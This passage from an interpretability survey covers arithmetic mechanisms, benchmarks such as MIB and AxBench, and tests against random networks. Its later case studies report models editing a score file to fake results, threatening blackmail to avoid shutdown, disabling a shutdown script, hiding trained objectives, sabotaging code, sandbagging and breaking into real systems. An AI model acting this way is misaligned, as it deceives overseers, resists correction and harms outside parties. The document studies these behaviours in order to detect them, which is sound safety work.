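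The layer that forms the total therefore seems more organised than a bag of heuristics, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. The later layers, which turn the total into a token, may be less organised. Even in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that simple trigonometric functions did not describe the output of neurons in these later layers well. Nikankin and colleagues studied all the layers from 16 onwards together, so many of the rules they found may belong to this last stage.

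Other conflicts may come from differences between the models. Neurons in Llama multiply two readings of the residual stream, while those in GPT-J don't, so Llama has an easier way to combine two numbers. How a model reads and writes numbers also matters. All the models in the neuron studies write a two-digit answer as a single token. A model that writes the tens digit first needs the carry before it writes the ones digit, so computing one is more useful to it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports an explicit carry in a small transformer trained on multiplication. It argues that this doesn't contradict the studies of large models, whose training data never forced them to learn a systematic carry.

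The table below compares the accounts, with a prediction for each that these studies did not test.

| Method and account | Claim | Main evidence | Untested prediction | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing: digits on circles | Models encode each digit of a number separately | Probes recover all the digits of 91–92% of numbers | Moving the tens digit of 27 to the opposite side of its circle in 27 + 64 changes the answer to 141 | Edits gave the exact intended number only 10–15% of the time |
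| Causal abstraction: the carry | Llama 3.1 8B stores a carry and adds it to the tens | Swaps succeed with a flexible linear map | If the carry has a nonlinear code, erasing it makes many sums with a carry 10 too low | Removing the subspace hardly affects accuracy, and similar maps change answers by 1 to 9 |
| Causal abstraction: the total | Llama 3.1 8B forms the total in layer 18 | Swaps succeed, and removing 28 neurons cuts accuracy from 95% to 24% | The same subspace holds the result of "four months before July" | The algorithm doesn't say how the model adds |
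| Mechanistic: rules in neurons | Llama 3 8B combines many simple rules | Removing a rule's neurons does most harm to the sums it covers | Removing only the neurons for ranges leaves most last digits correct | People chose the rules, and the neurons may form a larger pattern |
| Mechanistic: helix and clock | GPT-J adds angles on several circles | The helix has nearly the same effect as the real activations | Some components multiply a cosine for one number by a cosine for the other | Nobody has isolated the multiplication, and the fit is weaker in Llama |
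| Mechanistic: two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an estimate with a last digit | The attribution graph for 36 + 59 | When Claude gets a sum wrong, it usually misses by exactly 10 | The graph leaves out part of the computation |

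## How the methods fare against known answers, simple baselines and random networks

Nobody knows for certain how Llama adds two numbers, so researchers can't check the rival accounts against a known answer. They can still test the methods that produced those accounts. They can apply a method to a network whose algorithm they already know, compare it with something much simpler that does the same job, or run it on a network with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so a method that reports a learned mechanism there is wrong.

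### Networks with known algorithms

A researcher can build a network with a known algorithm by writing a short program and having a compiler translate it into a transformer's weights. The tiny transformer that reports what share of its tokens are "x" was built this way. The compiler assigns each step to particular components, so the researcher knows exactly which components carry out each step. But compiled weights differ from trained ones, so a method could succeed on compiled networks and still fail on ordinary models. InterpBench, a collection of small networks from 2024, is a compromise. Its designers trained each network so that swapping its activations has the effects expected from a chosen circuit.

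A toy model with known features provides a similar test for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an SAE whose learned directions matched the true features with a precision of 1.00. A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the SAE works, because a feature can have the right direction but never activate when the property is present. The score also doesn't account for sign, so a learned direction may point exactly the wrong way, and adding it would have the opposite effect.

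### Finding circuits in MIB

Most methods papers use their own tasks and scores, which makes the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common benchmark with two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for locating the variables of an algorithm. The tasks are indirect-object sentences, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and a small network trained to use a known circuit for the indirect-object task.

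In the circuit track, each method ranks the model's connections by importance. The benchmark builds circuits $C_k$ from the top-ranked share $k$ of connections, from 0.1% to 100%, and patches everything else from a second prompt. The faithfulness of each circuit is

$f(C_k) = \frac{D(C_k) - D(\varnothing)}{D(N) - D(\varnothing)}$

where $D$ is the logit difference between the two prompts' answers, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. The main score is the average distance from a perfect match:

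$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$

A ranking that recovers nothing until the last step, when the circuit grows from 50% of the connections to 100%, scores 0.75, about the same as random rankings. A score of 0.03 is excellent, but a method could get it with circuits that recover nothing until they contain about 3% of the connections. ACDC's circuit for predicting years contained only about 0.2%.

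The first column below gives the probability that the method ranks a true connection in the known circuit above a false one, so higher is better. Lower is better in the other columns.

| Method | Known circuit | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Colour questions, Llama | Easy science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
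| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, second prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| – with gradients at several points between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| – with gradients at several points between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
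| Similarity between components, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Attribution patching with gradients at several points between the two inputs did best overall. It often beat the exact patching it approximates, which did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples, and that the effects of single connections don't predict what happens when many are missing.

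The methods also rank differently in the first column than in the others. Replacing activations with averages gave worse circuits on every task in the trained models, but was better at finding the connections of the known circuit. The benchmark scores circuits by patching in activations from a second prompt, which favours methods that do the same. The difference in ranking is weak evidence because there is only one known circuit, but it suggests that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well without containing the right connections.

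A second score, CPR, is the area under $f$ itself, so circuits score higher if they favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The best method's score for Gemma on indirect-object sentences was 3.20, far above the 1 that would mean the circuit matched the full model. Such a circuit leaves out components that push the model away from the right answer, so it is a poor description of everything the model does.

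*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of four methods, which raised GPT-2's CPR from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded connections that helped on some samples of prompts and hurt on others. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but on Llama's colour questions the team scored 0.45, worse than the 0.09 from plain attribution patching.

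These scores measure whether a method finds the right parts, but not whether researchers assign those parts the right roles. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses InterpBench networks to test whether AI agents can explain what a circuit's components do.

### Finding variables: alignment search, learned features and plain activations

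Two benchmarks from 2024 had already compared methods by swapping activations. CausalGym, by Aryaman Arora and colleagues, used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and tested whether the directions found by probes and other methods could change a model's next word. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. RAVEL, by Jing Huang and colleagues, tested whether a method can isolate one fact about an entity. If a researcher copies the part of the activations that represents Paris's continent into a prompt about Tokyo, the model should place Tokyo in Europe but still say that people there speak Japanese. A version of DAS trained on several attributes at once did best.

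MIB's variable track uses the same kind of swap. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option, D, in the base prompt, and the second option, L, in a source prompt with options K, L, M and N. Copying the position from the source prompt should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base prompt, while copying the letter should make it answer L.

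The table gives interchange-intervention accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The middle three methods learn which units to swap: entries of the residual stream, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or SAE features.

| What the researchers swap | Letter, colour questions | Position, colour questions | Position, easy science | Carry in addition |
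|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Selected entries | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| Selected SAE features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
| The whole activation | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) |

The last row shows why baselines matter, because at the best layer a researcher can swap the letter perfectly without any method for isolating it. The position is a better test, and DAS clearly helped there, as expected, since it is the only method that builds its directions from the proposed algorithm. The middle rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same selection procedure, and SAE features did worse than plain entries in every column. No method did well on the carry, which agrees with the other evidence against it.

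Mueller and colleagues call any entry of an activation a neuron, so their result is about entries of the residual stream, not the neurons that Arora and colleagues used to explain verb agreement.

Later methods have raised these scores. Arad and colleagues report significant gains from low-dimensional and nonlinear maps, although nonlinear maps need extra checks because they can reach high accuracy even on untrained networks. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into regions, each with its own local directions. This method beat SAEs by up to 15 points on the colour questions, and both SAEs and principal components by 3 to 16 points on RAVEL. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds two controls by limiting its method to as many dimensions as DAS uses and requiring both methods to beat a random subspace of the same size.

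### Detecting and steering known concepts

An SAE might still be useful for detecting a concept or making a model talk about it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features, which should have favoured SAEs. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. The detection test included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

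In the steering test, each method altered the model's activations while the model responded to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0.

| Method | Detection (guessing scores 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
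|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best SAE feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Much of the SAEs' weakness in detection came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature using the training texts instead of the labels, the SAEs' score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did almost as well without looking inside the model, so high scores on this test are poor evidence about internal representations. Linear probes detected concepts well but steered the model badly, which is another sign that the best direction for reading a property may be a poor one for changing it.

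*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes under difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025, when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. A probe on about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new kinds, and a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

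Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests judge them on the wrong task. To train a probe, a researcher must first think of a concept and collect examples of it. An SAE can suggest concepts that nobody was looking for, and the researcher can then train probes for any that matter. Wu and colleagues accept that the two approaches can be complementary, and blame part of the SAEs' poor performance on automatic labels, which tend to describe single words rather than abstract ideas. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the steering result itself and argues that SAEs can beat simple baselines, based on tests with Gemma 2 9B and text from Stack Exchange forums.

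The reply is a good reason to keep using SAEs for exploration, but discoveries still need testing. Researchers usually pick a feature because it is active when a behaviour occurs, then use it to change that behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that the feature more strongly associated with a behaviour does not necessarily have the larger effect on it.

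### Readable features in random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. In a separate prompt, Llama then used the description to judge whether tokens in new texts were marked correctly.

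In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, which may be enough for an SAE to find a feature for that word.

In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of abstract concepts, while in random models features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are and always including a random network for comparison. They also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

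### The dead salmon and tests against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for running many tests. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a BERT model whose weights were random. They averaged its activations over each of 300 film reviews and found that many of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than guessing would.

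Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $b$ is how many score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$

With 100 random networks, of which 3 match the trained one, this is 4/101, or about 0.04.

They applied this test to probes for three properties. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable from those on the random networks. For the locations of places, they kept Pythia-160m's trained embeddings and randomised the other layers. Probes on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and probes after the random layers still accounted for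 about 38%. By the final layers of the fully trained model, probes accounted for clearly more of the variation than either.

Despite these results, the earlier layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the words and random layers don't destroy it. A random network is therefore the right comparison for testing whether training made a property easier to read. If the claim is only that the property can be decoded, a probe's success on a random network is a valid result. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address a different problem, that the probe itself may have memorised the answers.

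### When several causal explanations fit

Interventions don't solve the problem by themselves. In a second example from Méloux and colleagues, a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Someone looking for a circuit sets every node outside it to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same:

| | $X = 1$ | $X = 0$ | $X = 0$, $A$ set to 1 | $X = 0$, $B$ set to 1 |
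|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with $B$ only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the network's ordinary behaviour. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, and no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break it. Only the interchange interventions, in the last two columns, show that the circuit needs both nodes. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

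Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would first state which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure errors. The best explanation has the lowest average error on those questions. IIA fits this scheme because it is 1 minus the average error when the questions are interchange interventions. The researcher should report how much error remains, how the result varies with the data and settings, and every explanation that fits equally well. In the example, a study without the last two columns should report that $A$ alone, $B$ alone and both together all fit.

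Researchers can still choose questions that favour a particular explanation, but the scheme makes that choice visible. Méloux and colleagues also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step ladder, which rises from associations to the average effects of interventions, and then to what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how they interpreted common verbs. For example, they counted "encodes" as potentially a strong causal claim, though some authors may only mean that a probe can read the property.

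Their examples show what a researcher would have to add to make a stronger claim:

| Result | What it supports | A stronger claim | What the stronger claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe reads a property | The property is decodable | The model uses it | An intervention on the property that changes the output |
| A label predicts when an SAE feature is active | The label describes when it activates | The feature plays that role in the model | An intervention on the feature |
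| Patching some components changes a behaviour | They can affect it on the tested prompts | They are the mechanism | Evidence that the behaviour depends on them and that no other set would do |
| Adding a direction changes a behaviour | The direction can control it | The model has a variable for that concept | The same effect in other settings, and swaps with the predicted results |

Barez and colleagues turn similar demands into a checklist in their November 2026 survey. They ask whether importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, and whether it survives a new random seed or a reworded prompt. They also ask whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. For a set of components $S$ and a performance score $M$, two of the measures are

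$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{full model})}, \quad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only } S)}{M(\text{full model})}$

A component can contribute to a model's output and still have a low necessity score. The name movers in GPT-2 small would score close to 0, because backup heads take over when they are removed. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each result with results from random sets of the same number of components, and comparing learned features with random directions, principal components, neurons and ordinary probes.

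Barez and colleagues propose testing whether people can use an explanation by asking two groups to predict a model's outputs on new prompts and showing the explanation to only one group. They concede that such studies are expensive and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary. The result would also depend on who takes part, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean little to a doctor or an engineer.

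## Cases in which internal evidence changed the explanation of behaviour

Someone investigating a model in use usually has only its behaviour and several possible explanations, without the known answers that benchmarks have. Internal evidence is worth the effort if it favours one explanation, an intervention then confirms that explanation, and an easier behavioural test would not have done as well.

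### A rhyme chosen before the line

Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written towards it. The couplet fits both explanations, but Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find the first.

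Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line of a couplet. When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line ended in "habit". When they injected features for "green", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "green". The injected word became the last word in about 70% of the couplets they tried. The middle of the line also changed to suit the new ending, so the features must have influenced more than the final word.

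Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports the same pattern with a different method. The planned word was present at the start of the line, and replacing it changed the whole line.

Someone without access to the activations could have found some evidence of planning by collecting many second lines, deleting the last word of each, and checking whether readers could guess the rhyme from the rest. If readers could, the rhyme must have affected the earlier words. But this test would not show when the model settled on a word, or that "habit" was an alternative.

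### The global workspace study

Anthropic's study takes its name from a theory in neuroscience, in which many specialised processes in the brain share information through a small common channel. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude, using the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap later applied to neurons. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), defines the lens at layer $\ell$ as

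$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, and $t'$ is the same position as $t$ or a later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, rescaling the result and applying the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model output at some point, whether or not it outputs them this time.

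For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" partway through the layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether Claude used it, the researchers exchanged the activation's values along the directions for two words and let the model continue:

| Task | Swap | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
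| Name the sport Claude was asked to think of | Soccer → Rugby | Soccer | Rugby |
| Legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider → Ant | 8 | 6 |
| Capital of France | France → China | Paris | Beijing |
| Language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Spanish | French |
| Famous author in that language | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

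The sport test is weaker evidence than the spider test. The direction for "Rugby" is by definition one that makes the model more likely to say "rugby", so the swap might change the answer even if Claude had stored its choice elsewhere. In the spider test, the direction for "ant" was not built to promote "6", so a later step must have used the swapped word to look up the number of legs. The same France-to-China swap also changed the answers about language, continent and currency, so several later steps seem to use one shared representation.

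The last row of the table shows that Claude needed this representation to name the language or reason about it, but not to keep writing in Spanish.

The researchers then removed the most active of these word directions at every point in a text. Claude still wrote fluently, classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it summarised texts and wrote rhyming poetry worse than a much smaller model. This supports the idea that Claude uses these directions for reasoning, although harder tasks may be more sensitive to any kind of damage.

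As with Dallas and Austin, correct answers alone couldn't have revealed the intermediate step. Asking the model to write out its steps would not settle the matter either, because it might then solve the problem differently. (Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition did not match its attribution graph.)

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Anthropic released a less noisy version in October 2026 that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

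The readouts are harder to interpret when they seem to reveal a motive. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens listed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anyone who read the log could have discovered the edit without the lens. The readouts suggest that the model was trying to make the numbers look plausible, but "manipulation" could also describe the change to the file.

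Anthropic has better evidence that these representations affect honesty. Its researchers trained a model only on what to say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in uninterrupted tasks, during which the lens listed words such as "honest" and "integrity". Removing these representations undid most of the improvement.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

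In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The new model seemed better aligned, but it was also much better at recognising tests, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains. A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic found a direction for evaluation awareness in the model's activations, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

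The intervention changed the explanation of the perfect score, because some of the good behaviour evidently depended on the model representing its situation as a test. The 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and may have had other effects on the model.

The workspace study examined one test in more detail. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional". It also listed "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice.

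Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in normal runs of this test, but it did in some runs when the researchers switched off the representations associated with being tested. Removing the representation of "fictional" might also change how a model understands the emails, so the best comparison is with removing unrelated representations of similar strength.

Behavioural evidence had already suggested the same thing. In Anthropic's 2025 study of this scenario, Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This is only a correlation, and it depends on the model stating its suspicion. More realistic tests would help even when the model doesn't state it, but testers would still need to find out whether the model had recognised them as tests. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente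 and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without writing that it was one.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and tested whether auditors could find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and to conceal this. The model also exploited errors that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit.

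The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly. This explained many quirks at once, such as adding chocolate to an unlikely recipe, which an auditor might otherwise dismiss as isolated.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and did not find it.

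This result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appears. The successful teams had two advantages over the fourth, and they combined sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. We therefore can't tell from the contest how much the internal evidence contributed, and four teams are too few for a precise comparison. In a follow-up, the researchers found that a behavioural method also worked. When they made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it was less likely to conceal the objective.

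Later tools have relied less on the training data. When Anthropic applied the Jacobian lens to a model trained to satisfy the biases of reward models, the lens listed "reward" and "bias". In a second model, trained to write subtly sabotaged code, it listed "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately" at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests, even when the code looked unremarkable. It listed no such words for an unmodified model. But the researchers already knew what was wrong with both models, so they could recognise the relevant words more easily than an auditor starting from nothing.

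### Investigating real incidents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) investigates four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had planted this behaviour. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

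The models' actions fit at least two explanations. The models might have had no reason to doubt that the systems were simulated, in which case the main fault was the misconfiguration. Or they might have had evidence that the systems were real and carried on anyway. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted such evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment.

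*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives these investigations as an example of recent work by Anthropic's interpretability team. They often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its context drove the decision.

A behavioural test can address the second question. Investigators can rerun a recorded session many times, with and without a sign that a server is real, and count how often the model stops. This test is less useful for telling whether a model that continues failed to recognise the sign or recognised it but gave it little weight. Reading the activations just after the sign could help distinguish these possibilities, and strengthening a representation of "real" would test whether that representation affects the decision. Whether to call the behaviour reckless would still be a matter of judgement.

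Sonnet 4.5 behaved better in the blackmail scenario when it represented the situation as a test, but in the incidents, treating real systems as part of a test contributed to the harm.

### Detecting deception without explaining it

Deception probes have a more limited purpose than these investigations. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from Llama 3.3 70B. They used pairs of conversations in which the model was told either to be honest or to be dishonest about simple facts. The researchers then tested the probe on more realistic deception. In one test, the model traded shares on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

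The probe ranked a deceptive response above an honest one with a probability between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. It caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold that produced false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations.

The probe's usefulness depends on how common deception is. Suppose that 100 responses in a million are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them, but it would also wrongly flag about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged responses would be deceptive. A company could send the flagged responses to a slower and more accurate check, but it couldn't treat a flag as proof of deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probe promising for monitoring but not yet a robust defence.

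A detector like this can work without explaining why the model deceives. It only needs a direction that reliably accompanies deception in the situations where people use the detector, even if that direction doesn't help produce the lie. In the insider-trading test, the probe could give the same high score whether the model was trying to protect its position, please the manager or continue the kind of story it has read in training.

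The explanation matters more when developers want to stop a model from deceiving. If they train the model to lower its score on a deception probe, it may become more honest, or it may continue to deceive but encode the deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. Knowing how the model produces the deception would help developers tell which has happened.

*Liars' Bench* (2025), a later test of lie detectors, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models. The lies differ in what they are about and in the model's reason for lying. The three detection methods tested, some of which used activations, consistently missed certain types of lie. They had particular trouble when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie, for example because the model was concealing something it had learned in training. Reading activations would be most valuable in these cases, because a person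 can't catch the lie by checking the text.

### When reading the reasoning was enough

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a simpler explanation for behaviour that, from the model's outputs, looked like self-preservation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down if it requested the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, in some runs even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

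Examining the activations of such a large model would have been expensive, so the researchers first read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. This suggested that conflicting instructions had confused Gemini. It could not both finish the problems and allow itself to be shut down, and it sometimes prioritised the problems. When the researchers edited the prompt to say that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied.

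The simpler explanation predicts this result, and the result is strong evidence that the conflict between the instructions mattered. It doesn't completely rule out a weak tendency towards self-preservation that a clear instruction could override. To test for that, researchers could replace the shutdown with an event that stops the work but leaves the model running. If the model obstructed both events equally often, the obstruction would seem to be aimed at continuing the task.

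This approach worked because Gemini's written reasoning contained the explanation, and it would be less useful with a model that reached the same decision without writing down its reasons.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, a benchmark from 2026, compares internal and external tools on a larger scale. It contains 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, including excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The models do not reveal these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent investigates each model with a given set of tools, and the benchmark records whether the agent identifies the behaviour.

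Tools that use activations sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts, especially those that used another language model to write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools produced useful evidence by themselves but did not make the agent more successful. To benefit from a tool, the agent also has to choose when to use it, separate its useful results from its errors and decide what to try next.

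The training method also made a large difference. Behaviours that models had learned from invented documents were easier to find than those they had learned from demonstrations. Marks and colleagues had used documents to teach their model about reward models, so success in the contest between the four teams may overstate how easily auditors would find an objective that a model had acquired in another way.

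AuditBench tested particular tools with a particular agent, so its ranking could change with other tools or another agent. On another auditing task that also involved a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

### What the laboratories decided to study

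Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a measurable task to stand in for it. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the chain of thought, steering and probing, and develops more complicated ones only if these fail. The team says that this approach goes beyond mechanistic interpretability, and it is not concerned about what the work is called.

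The team's own work on sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. In 2024, it had judged progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of features. In hindsight, the team couldn't say what a smaller reconstruction error meant for anyone trying to understand a model. It learned more from practical tasks, such as its test on harmful prompts, in which an ordinary probe did better than the autoencoders. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, also pointed to Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering worked better against evaluation awareness than more complex methods.

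Critics think this approach could prevent important discoveries. One commenter on the team's post argued that researchers can rarely predict how a breakthrough will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller improvements. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important results, and wants part of the field to continue it. But it expects too many researchers to choose such work because they enjoy it, so it recommends checking after about two weeks whether a project shows signs of progress.

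*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how the approach measures success. Interpretability methods require substantial resources, and researchers compare them with behavioural methods that don't. The essay argues that the work that continues will be whatever does well on the chosen metric, even if it adds little understanding. It gives natural language autoencoders as an example, because we can't trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be false.

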